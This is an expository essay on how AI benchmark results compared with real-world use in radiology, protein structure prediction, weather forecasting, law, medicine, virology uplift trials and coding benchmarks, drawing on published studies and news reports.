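Hinton told people to "stop training radiologists now" because he expected programs to read medical images better than doctors soon, as Jones (2026) recalls in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*. He was partly right about the programs, which match or beat specialists on some kinds of scan, but wrong about the jobs, at least over the following ten years. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training positions in radiology in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, and vacancy rates were the highest ever. Mousa puts radiologists' average income that year at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, gives a higher average of $571,000.

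By 2025 the FDA had cleared more than 700 AI programs for radiology, but by one 2024 estimate only 48% of radiologists used any AI. In a 2025 survey of people who had begun trying or using AI in radiology, 19% reported a high degree of success. According to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, radiologists mainly use AI to decide which scans to read first, improve picture quality and help summarise reports.

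Mousa's essay gives several reasons why radiology jobs held up. Programs often do worse in hospitals than on benchmarks. Most look for a single problem in a single type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them for an ordinary day's work. About 60% of the programs deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of American scans.

The law and insurance also keep doctors involved. The maker of a program that works without a doctor must show, to get approval, that the program will reject any image it can't read reliably, and many malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that no doctor has checked. IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic retinopathy, has met these conditions. It accepts only adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease and refers patients to an eye doctor when their photographs are poor. Its maker agrees to pay for harm from the program's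 errors if the clinic follows the instructions.

Mousa also argues that faster reading needn't reduce the number of radiologists. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, and when reading gets quicker, doctors order more scans. After hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, one in Vancouver found that its radiologists got through 98% more CT work in the same time. No radiologists lost their jobs, and from 2000 to 2008 the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%.

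The history of digital imaging is good evidence that demand can absorb large gains in speed. But digital images only made radiologists faster, whereas a program that can work alone might replace them, so this history is less reassuring about the future. The 36% figure is also old, and one reader of the essay pointed out that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans. The requirement that a doctor check each scan is probably the most important factor, because while it lasts, even an excellent program can only make radiologists faster.

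Some hospital managers would like to drop that requirement. Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace a great many radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* disputes this. The MASAI trial can't settle the disagreement, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in it.

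## Protein structures and weather forecasts

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, came into wide use soon after its best-known test victory, unlike Google's mammography system. It won in late 2020, and biologists had free access to its predictions by the following summer. Programs that forecast the weather by learning from past weather spread almost as quickly. WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) dates the first of them to around 2022, and by 2025 forecasters in Europe and the United States were using them in their daily work.

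### The CASP contest

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Reading a protein's sequence, the order of its amino acids, is cheap. Finding its shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Experimenters have published about 130,000 different structures since the 1970s, covering less than 0.1% of the proteins with known sequences.

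CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, tests how well programs can predict a protein's shape from its sequence. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have found but not yet published, or expect to find soon. According to CASP, they posted the sequences online from May to August 2020, and about 100 research groups had until mid-September to send in predictions. Independent assessors compared the predictions with the experimental results as those results became available.

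Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, call blind testing a core part of CASP's design. A *blind test* is one whose answers could not have been available to the system or its builders beforehand. The system can't have memorised the answers, and its builders can't adjust it until it gets them right. They also can't make a hundred attempts and show the best one, because they can't check which is best.

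The main score, GDT (global distance test), runs from 0 to 100. A computer lays the predicted chain over the real one and counts the percentage of amino acids that lie within a certain distance of their true positions. The usual version averages the percentages for four distances, 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre):

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4.

A prediction with 80% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 92% within 2, 98% within 4 and all of them within 8 would score 92.5.

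AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, according to AIhub. Its median on the hardest proteins was 87.0. The best score on such proteins had been around 40 in 2016 and under 60 in 2018, when the first version of AlphaFold achieved it. AlphaFold 2 beat every other group on all but two of the difficult proteins, and 86% of its predictions for them scored above 70. This consistency was evidence of reliability that a single spectacular prediction would not have provided.

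The contest probably overstated how well the program predicts protein structures in general, because a protein can be a test case only if someone can determine its structure by experiment. This excludes proteins whose structures are too hard to determine, including some that have no stable shape to predict.

### Knowing which parts to trust

AlphaFold 2 deals with this problem by giving every amino acid in a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates how closely the distances between that amino acid and its neighbours would match those in an experimental structure. Users can normally rely on parts that score above 90 even for fine detail, and on parts between 70 and 90 for the general path of the chain. The predicted shape of parts below 50 is too unreliable to use. A score that low often indicates a floppy stretch with no fixed shape, which many proteins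 have.

A second estimate covers the position of one part of the protein relative to another. AlphaFold 2 can predict two halves of a protein correctly but join them at the wrong angle, and users can tell from this estimate when that is likely.

A chemist looking for a place where a drug might attach can therefore check the amino acids around that spot and ignore a badly predicted tail elsewhere. In the Thai eye clinics, a rejected photograph meant another trip for the patient. A low-confidence stretch of protein causes the user much less trouble, because the rest of the prediction is still useful.

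The scores are AlphaFold 2's own estimates, and a high score can be wrong. They also don't show whether a protein changes shape when another molecule binds to it, because the program predicts one shape for the chain and leaves out other kinds of molecules.

### What biologists did with AlphaFold

In July 2021 DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory put hundreds of thousands of predicted structures in a free public database. Google DeepMind (2025) counts more than 35,000 papers that cite AlphaFold and more than 200,000 that use elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. The second figure presumably includes a lot of indirect use. According to an undated Google DeepMind page, over 2 million researchers in more than 190 countries have used the database.

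These numbers clearly show adoption, but they don't measure how much more science got done. An Innovation Growth Lab study (2025), done with Google DeepMind's support, linked AlphaFold 2 to a 2.5% rise in publications for individual researchers and 5.1% for laboratories. Google DeepMind prefers to cite the study's finding that researchers using AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more novel experimental structures.

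Hill and Stein found that the overall rate at which researchers deposited experimental structures in the public Protein Data Bank was almost unchanged. Both findings can be true if the busiest laboratories were the quickest to adopt AlphaFold, and Hill and Stein cite research by Yu (2026) that found they were. The 40% figure therefore probably overstates AlphaFold's own contribution.

Laboratories have kept doing slow, expensive experiments that a program could apparently replace, partly because they now use the program's predictions in those experiments. An X-ray experiment produces a pattern of spots, and researchers often need a rough guess at the protein's shape to interpret it. They used to base this guess on the known structure of a similar protein, if there was one. Hill and Stein found a sharp rise in methods that start from such a guess after AlphaFold's release, concentrated among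 proteins with no similar experimental structure. A badly wrong guess won't fit the spots, so the experiment usually exposes the error. Habit may matter too, since many of these scientists have secure jobs and like the work they trained for.

AlphaFold's effect on other biologists was larger. Hill and Stein examined 570,000 well-studied proteins, only 8% of which had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. The predictions added little for that 8% and a great deal for the rest, so they compared how research on the two groups changed after 2021. Basic research on the proteins without experimental structures rose by 16% to 25% relative to the others, and by more towards the end of the period. This difference is AlphaFold's effect if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Sun, Choi and Yin tracked 245,396 experimental structures and likewise found that attention moved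 towards more novel proteins.

### How forecasters check a forecast

Every weather forecast is a blind test, because nobody knows the answer when the forecaster publishes it. The US National Hurricane Center, for example, predicts a storm's position and strongest winds every six hours, for up to five days ahead. After the season its staff compare each prediction with the "best track", a record of where the storm went and how strong it was that they draw up afterwards. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, explain the scoring. The track error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions. To allow for easy and hard seasons, the centre also calculates

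skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f)/e_b,

where e_f is the forecast's error and e_b is the error of a simple baseline, which extrapolates from the storm's current motion and the habits of past storms. In the Atlantic in 2025, official forecasts for two days ahead missed by 99 km on average and had a skill of 72%. The baseline must therefore have missed by about 350 km.

A conventional weather model solves the equations that govern the atmosphere, which takes a supercomputer. A machine-learning model learns from decades of records to predict the weather some hours ahead, and forecasts further ahead by repeating that prediction. It runs far faster but still needs a good description of the current weather to start from, which at present comes from the conventional system.

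### Google's hurricane model

Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*. The model forecasts in six-hour steps and produces 50 or more possible outcomes each time. They chose its design using storms from 2022, then tested it on storms from 2023 and 2024, each time training it only on data from earlier years. Five days ahead, its average track error was 230 km, compared with 370 km for the leading conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The ECMWF system was that accurate only up to about 3.75 days ahead, so the new model provided roughly 30 hours' more warning.

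Alet and colleagues also tested adding the model to the average of several models that forecasters already consult. This reduced track errors by 28% on average but wind speed errors by only 6%.

The test on 2023 and 2024 was careful but not strictly blind, because the storms were over and their tracks were public. Google ran the model live from June 2025, and the National Hurricane Center began using it that season. The table compares the model's forecasts with the centre's official ones.

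| Season | Track | Wind speed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Atlantic | Slightly better up to three days ahead | About level | Cangialosi and colleagues |
| 2025, eastern Pacific | Better from two to five days ahead | Best single model up to two days ahead, then behind specialised hurricane models | Cangialosi and colleagues |
| 2026 to 6 September, Atlantic and Pacific | Up to 30% less error at five days | About level | Lowry |

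The 2026 figures are preliminary. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports them from a retired branch chief of the hurricane centre. Two of the four people who wrote the centre's 2025 report also helped write Google's paper, though measuring errors in nautical miles leaves little room for favouritism. The official forecasters could also consult Google's model, so the comparison does not test unaided people against AI.

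The earlier test predicted the live results well for track and less well for wind speed. On past storms, the model had beaten HAFS, the American government's specialised hurricane model, at every forecast range, although its lead was statistically significant only up to about three days. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, versions of HAFS did better than the model in forecasts made 60 hours or more ahead.

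The most publicised success came in October 2026, when Hurricane Isaias hit Destin, Florida. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that, three days ahead, Google's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the main conventional systems put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours late. But Isaias was the Atlantic's only hurricane that year, according to Commander (2026) in *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*. The eastern Pacific had ten, so it provides better evidence for 2026.

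Users want forecasts to be stable as well as accurate. Google's predictions for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, had much smaller errors than the official ones, but at first they varied a lot from one run to the next. Lowry points out that officials deciding whether to evacuate an island need a forecast that doesn't swing every six hours, and that the human forecasters deliberately give up some accuracy for that stability.

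### ECMWF's move to daily use

ECMWF, which serves national weather services across Europe, put its own machine-learning model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into regular operation alongside its conventional model on 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that each AIFS forecast used about 1,000 times less energy than a conventional one. On 1 July, ECMWF added a version that produces 51 possible forecasts at a time.

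ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* found that AIFS's errors were 5% to 15% lower than the conventional model's for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. For rain, the improvement was equivalent to up to a day of extra warning. Countries that use the forecasts also found the machine-learning ones "less jumpy", so the problem with Lowell isn't a general fault of the method.

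The main weakness of AIFS was in predicting the strength of storms. It predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones much better than ECMWF's conventional model but tended to underestimate their winds, and Lowry describes its wind forecasts in 2025 as less skillful than a simple climatological average. One reason is that AIFS uses a 31 km grid, while the conventional model uses a 9 km grid, and a hurricane's strongest winds blow in a narrow ring that a coarse grid smooths out. The conventional model also had little or no skill at predicting hurricane winds that year, so the problem is not unique to machine learning.

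Google avoided the problem by also training its model on records of nearly 5,000 individual cyclones. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (2026), ECMWF's Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues used a simpler method, adjusting the forecasts after the model had produced them. On storms from 2025, the correction cut errors in strength to about a third of their previous size, according to Lowry, but it doesn't yet apply to the 51-forecast version that professionals prefer.

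ECMWF reports that its learned model, AIFS, forecast the snowstorm that hit the American Gulf Coast on 21 January 2025, a roughly once-in-100-years event there. Many meteorologists had expected learned models to fail on any event rarer than those in their training data. The forecast is a partial counterexample, but one storm can't establish how often AIFS gets such events right.

### Why these results carried over

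The tests gave AlphaFold 2 and the weather models the tasks their users wanted done. Biologists want to predict a protein's shape from its sequence, which is the task in CASP, and forecasters want to predict where a storm will go. IBM, by contrast, had to assume that skill at answering quiz clues would carry over to choosing cancer treatments. The protein and weather tests also used new cases, so a program that had only memorised old structures or storms would have done badly.

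MYCIN's test also had both features, but MYCIN didn't fit into a doctor's working day. By contrast, a biologist can look up a protein in a web browser, and the National Hurricane Center already had decades of practice adding new models to its forecasts. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the centre tested the AI models before relying on them, then used them alongside its other tools.

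Those routines also limit the damage from mistakes. Conventional and AI models tend to go wrong in different ways, so forecasters know to be careful when the models' forecasts differ, and averaging the forecasts cancels part of the error. The X-ray experiment similarly provides a check on AlphaFold's predictions.

### From a structure to a drug

Andrei Lupas, one of the scientists who assessed AlphaFold 2 at CASP, said that it "will change medicine". Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so one might expect a sudden supply of protein structures to start a search for drugs that bind to the newly mapped proteins. One of the first steps is to test whether candidate molecules bind to the protein, and ChEMBL, a public database, collects published results of such tests.

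Hill and Stein found no increase in these tests on proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold, over the three years after its release. The estimate is noisy, and drug companies often keep such work private, so they could be running more tests than the database records. Hill and Stein also wrote in April 2026 that it was too early to expect new drugs on the market or even in clinical trials. The evidence so far is that AlphaFold changed which proteins biologists study, but there is no sign yet that it changed which ones drug developers pursue.

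The Innovation Growth Lab suggests that five years may be too short to see practical results, and that AlphaFold 2 deals with only a small part of the work. Even a perfect structure saves a drug project only the months or years that an experiment would have taken. Chemists must still find a molecule that binds to the protein, gets to the right part of the body and does no serious harm, and doctors must then show in trials that it helps patients. The protein may also have little to do with the disease, which researchers cannot tell from its structure.

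Hill and Stein think biologists need to learn more about what the newly mapped proteins do before anyone can sensibly target them with drugs. If so, the rise in basic research on these proteins since 2021 should lead to more drug tests on them, which economists will be able to look for in ChEMBL.

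## Exam scores in law, medicine and virology

AlphaFold 2 and the weather models passed tests made up of the work their users wanted done. Bar and medical exams are less direct. They sample what candidates know, on the assumption that people who know that much can also look up a case or question a patient. That is reasonable for people, who usually learn these things together, but a language model learns mostly from text and may have the knowledge without the other skills. Since 2023, language models have matched or beaten human professionals on tests in law, medicine and virology. Each field now has some evidence of how people fared when they relied on the models.

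### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam, the test American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The previous model had scored below the 10th percentile. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported GPT-4's score as 297 out of 400, above Arizona's high pass mark of 273.

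Half the marks on this exam come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, points out that OpenAI gave no source for its percentile and that the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. OpenAI's figure is close to one on a chart of results from Illinois for February 2019. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than other candidates, so beating 90% of February candidates is much easier than beating 90% of law graduates. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam.

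Martínez accepted GPT-4's reported score of 298 but compared it with three different groups of candidates. The percentile among July candidates came from another Illinois chart. For the other two groups, Martínez estimated the average and spread of scores from official data and assumed that the scores followed a bell curve.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and writing tasks |
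|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The paper's abstract gives the whole-exam percentile in the last row as 48th instead of 45th, a difference too small to matter. Leaving out people who failed lowers the percentile so much because a passing score is higher than all of theirs. If 100 people take the exam for the first time and 30 fail, a score at the 62nd percentile is higher than all 30 failing scores but only 32 of the 70 passing ones, so it falls at about the 46th percentile among people who passed.

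The last row is the best comparison for judging whether GPT-4 could do a lawyer's work, and the essay column is probably the most relevant, since lawyers write for a living. The essay score is also less certain, because Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but found problems with how the essays had been graded. GPT-4 still passed, which no earlier OpenAI model had come close to doing. Its scores were roughly those of an average new lawyer, and OpenAI has released several generations of better models since.

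Martínez also doubts that the exam is a valid test of legal skill. It covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and a model trained on legal texts is in effect taking a closed-book exam as an open-book one. The practical tasks supply all the legal sources candidates need, so the exam doesn't test whether they can find real cases to support an argument.

### Invented citations in court

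Finding real cases was the skill that mattered in legal work. In June 2023, Manhattan federal judge P. Kevin Castel penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Castel attached one of the fake cases to his ruling. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), both of the main American legal databases then added it as a genuine case, with links to other fake cases, and took a few days to remove it.

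Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions that deal with such inventions, usually called *hallucinations*. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The quarterly numbers fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

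The decline may be smaller than it looks. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years, over 200 more than the database held at the end of 2025. Charlotin apparently found the additional ones late, and he will probably find more from recent months too.

Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 entries in October, including some in which the use of AI is only suspected or is disputed. In early 2025 Lee, a barrister, expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now.

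These counts don't show how often AI leads to a fake citation, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. If people used AI for 100,000 court filings in the third quarter of 2026, Charlotin's 376 decisions would amount to about one in 270. If they used it for 10 million, the decisions would amount to one in 27,000. Charlotin says, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered", and the spread of AI in law offices supports his view. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law students working at firms in the summer of 2026 said they used AI there, up from 80% a year earlier. If use rose while the number of decisions fell, the rate of detected fakes has probably fallen.

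The count of fakes is also incomplete. Charlotin's database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it omits fakes that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but didn't write about. It also seldom identifies the AI tool, so researchers can't use it to compare GPT-4 with its successors.

The counts also don't show whether lawyers are more careful than the public. People representing themselves accounted for about 60% of the American cases by June 2026, according to UNC Law Library, and 64% of Lee's British entries, but Lee warns that the two groups may use AI at very different rates.

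Specialist legal research tools look up real documents before they answer, but Magesh and colleagues (2025), cited by UNC Law Library, found that they still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. That is the error rate before a lawyer checks the output. A lawyer who looks up every case can use a tool with a 17% error rate and never file a fake citation. Without any checking, even a much better tool will eventually get a lawyer into trouble, and the bar exam score did not indicate how many users would check.

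### The Oxford study of medical advice

Medicine has better evidence than law because researchers have run randomised trials in which some people used a large language model (LLM) and others did not. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford published the largest such study of the general public, "Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public", in February 2026. It involved 1,298 people chosen to represent British adults, according to the Oxford Internet Institute.

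University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a study in which doctors wrote detailed scenarios, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out with friends, or a new mother who is always exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what the person should do next, for example see a family doctor or go to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use one of three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use any other method, and most chose a search engine, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

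*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios when given the scenarios directly, whereas people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases. People who used a search engine identified it in more than 40%, and Adam Mahdi, who led the research, told Science News that the difference was statistically meaningful. People using a model chose the right next step about 44% of the time, no better than the control group.

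The failures arose in conversation, since the models had the relevant knowledge. Participants tended to give information bit by bit and often didn't know which details mattered. The models' replies mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and some participants ignored a correct diagnosis. Small differences in wording also had large effects. Two participants described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o, including a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and was advised to get help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache" and was advised that it might be a migraine and to rest in a dark room, advice that could have been fatal.

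Doctors spend much of their training learning to get the important details out of patients. A written scenario gives the model these details, so the test leaves out questioning the patient, which is a large part of diagnosis. In an older study of 80 new hospital outpatients, which *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites, doctors reached the diagnosis they finally accepted in 66 cases after only reading the referral letter and questioning the patient.

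Conversation explains only part of the shortfall. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the right next step only about 56% of the time. The 94.9% score looked impressive partly because it measured how often the models named the condition, which matters less to someone at home with a bad headache than knowing whether to go to hospital.

In other ways, the study may understate how well models would help real patients. Its participants were not ill and were passing on a written description, so they could not answer a follow-up question about a symptom it left out, as a real patient could. The models were also from 2024. Newer ones could do better by asking better questions, although Mahdi argues that more medical knowledge would hardly have helped, since the models already had nearly all they needed.

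Tests of newer systems have had mixed results. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, advised waiting 24 to 48 hours for an appointment in more than half of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) then tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 similar scenarios. The models averaged 63.6% in an exam-style format and 70.1% when given the same kinds of problem as ordinary patients' messages, with no restrictions on the answer. An exam format can make a model look worse as well as better. But researchers wrote those messages, so the study did not test the step at which most of Bean's participants failed.

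### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training plus an internship. In early 2024, Penda added a language model to its electronic records. Clinicians had to click a button to get advice. They did so in only about 60% of visits, and they often didn't act on correct advice.

The second version, AI Consult, started in January 2025 and needed no click. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that it read the clinician's notes in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opened a warning that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. Penda first tried checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and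 found it awkward to take back. The final version checked each part of the record as soon as the clinician finished typing it. Penda also had to reduce the number of red warnings, because clinicians start to ignore a system that interrupts them constantly.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent doctors who reviewed visit records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. It prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14, which are large effects for a program that rarely interrupts clinicians. However, employees of Penda and OpenAI carried out the study, and the error counts relied on what clinicians wrote down. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference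 that could easily be due to chance.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a separate randomised trial that tested whether patients benefited. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to have access to AI Consult and 51 to work without it. Experts again judged the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with the tool, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

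After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The unadjusted result favored the control group. The two results probably differ because the groups were unevenly distributed across the clinics. One clinic contributed 585 control patients and 90 AI patients, and another contributed 401 and 1,088. The adjusted figure is fairer, but it is compatible with either a useful benefit or none.

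A larger trial might settle the question, but the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* suggests that it could need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rare outcomes such as death or a hospital stay. Many people who visit a clinic would recover whatever the clinician did, so even a real improvement in decisions prevents few bad outcomes. The tool cost about four US cents per patient, so a small benefit would justify it.

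AI Consult ran on GPT-4o (Michigan Public, 2026), one of the three models in the Oxford study. Members of the public using GPT-4o did no better than people using a search engine, while trained clinicians using AI Consult made fewer errors. The two studies measured different things, so the comparison is rough, but the most likely explanation for the difference is how people used the model. Clinicians already knew which symptoms to record, and AI Consult read their notes without anyone having to think of a question. MYCIN, by contrast, required doctors to log on and type in their answers.

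Even in Kenya, clinicians left much of the tool's good advice unused. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 cases in which the tool gave a red warning. The experts rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of the cases and rejected it completely in 23.2%.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

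Researchers test language models on virology to estimate how dangerous they could be, because much of what a virologist knows can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. The best-known of these tests is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. It asks about practical problems in laboratory work, and virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which include images, and it excludes explicitly hazardous material.

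Götting and colleagues reported that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%. On the questions without images, the experts scored 21.1%, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* places Beam, a newer model, among the highest scorers.

The experts' scores look strangely low for people answering questions in their own field. One reason is that a question can have several correct answers, and candidates have to select all of them and nothing else. An expert who judged each of five statements correctly 75% of the time would get the whole question right only about 24% of the time (0.75^5). So a model that scores twice as high as the experts does not necessarily know twice as much, though it clearly does better on this test.

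Someone planning harm would need to turn such answers into results, so the relevant measure is *uplift*, or how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured uplift on a computer by giving people with little experience the VCT and several other biology tests. Those with only the internet got about 5% of the answers right, and those who could also use language models got over 17%. On many of the tests, the models brought beginners close to the experts' level or above it. The exception was a test requiring long written answers about virology, on which the two groups did about equally well.

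### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this gain carries over to physical work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without a teacher on five laboratory tasks that together stood in for the skills needed to produce a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the ordinary internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' filters for dangerous requests switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

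The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Both figures were far below expectations.

| Share completing the three central tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed by the researchers when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
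| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial clearly refutes the forecast that about a quarter of the people with models would succeed, but not the underlying idea that models would roughly double a beginner's chances. With only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

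People with models mostly did better on the less demanding measures. They did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. On the central task with the result most favourable to models, 68.8% of people succeeded with them and 55.3% without. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, more people reached the step with models than without. After the trial, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Together, these results are decent evidence of a small benefit and do not rule out a moderate one.

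The gain was much smaller than on the computer-based tests partly because experts wrote the benchmark questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant facts. Beginners in a laboratory have to work out what has gone wrong before they can ask about it, and they may not recognise a bad answer. On one of the harder tasks, people using the models ordered their materials sooner but chose the right ones no more often, because the models gave wrong answers. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Between the second week and the eighth, the people with models came to think that the models had helped them less, while the people without them became more convinced that they were missing something useful.

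Another possible reason is poor *elicitation*, which means the prompting, tools and further training used to get the best performance from a model. Participants had only a four-hour course on using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture to ask what it showed. More practice might have helped, although people who used the models heavily did no better on the one task with enough successes to check.

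The trial is more realistic than a written test, but an attacker's situation would still be different. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. On the other hand, an attacker might have more than eight weeks, more training or better tools. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, which limits how much it can reassure people making safety decisions.

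The models used in the trial also date from mid-2025. Participants started with systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and got access to GPT-5 only on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. By December 2026 those models were well behind the best available ones, so the trial can't show how much a beginner would gain from a current model. A higher score on the VCT can't show this either, because the mid-2025 models already did better than experts on that test, yet few of their users finished the work.

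## Coding benchmarks and paid work

Programming suits language models better than laboratory work does, because code is text and a computer can run it to see whether it works. The best-known coding benchmarks also use real problems that programmers had to fix, so they seem closer to the job than a bar exam is to legal practice. Even so, scores from 2024 and 2025 overstated how much finished work the models could do. The gap between scores and finished work has since narrowed so quickly that several careful studies of it are already out of date.

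### How SWE-bench Verified scores a change

Much of the world's software comes from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. People report problems, called issues, and propose changes to fix them. The project's *maintainers* review each change and either merge it into the program or ask for corrections.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects, all of which people have already fixed. An *agent*, a language model that can take actions such as opening files and running commands, receives the text of an issue and a copy of the code from before the fix. After the agent changes the code, the benchmark runs tests, which are short programs that check how the code behaves. Some tests fail until the issue is fixed, and others check that existing features still work. A change that passes all the tests counts as correct without anyone having to read it.

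Scoring solutions with tests is easy and consistent, but programmers wrote those tests to check one particular fix. If a test calls a new function by the name the original programmer chose, and the issue never mentions that name, a correct solution that uses another name will fail. Other tests check so little that an incomplete solution passes.

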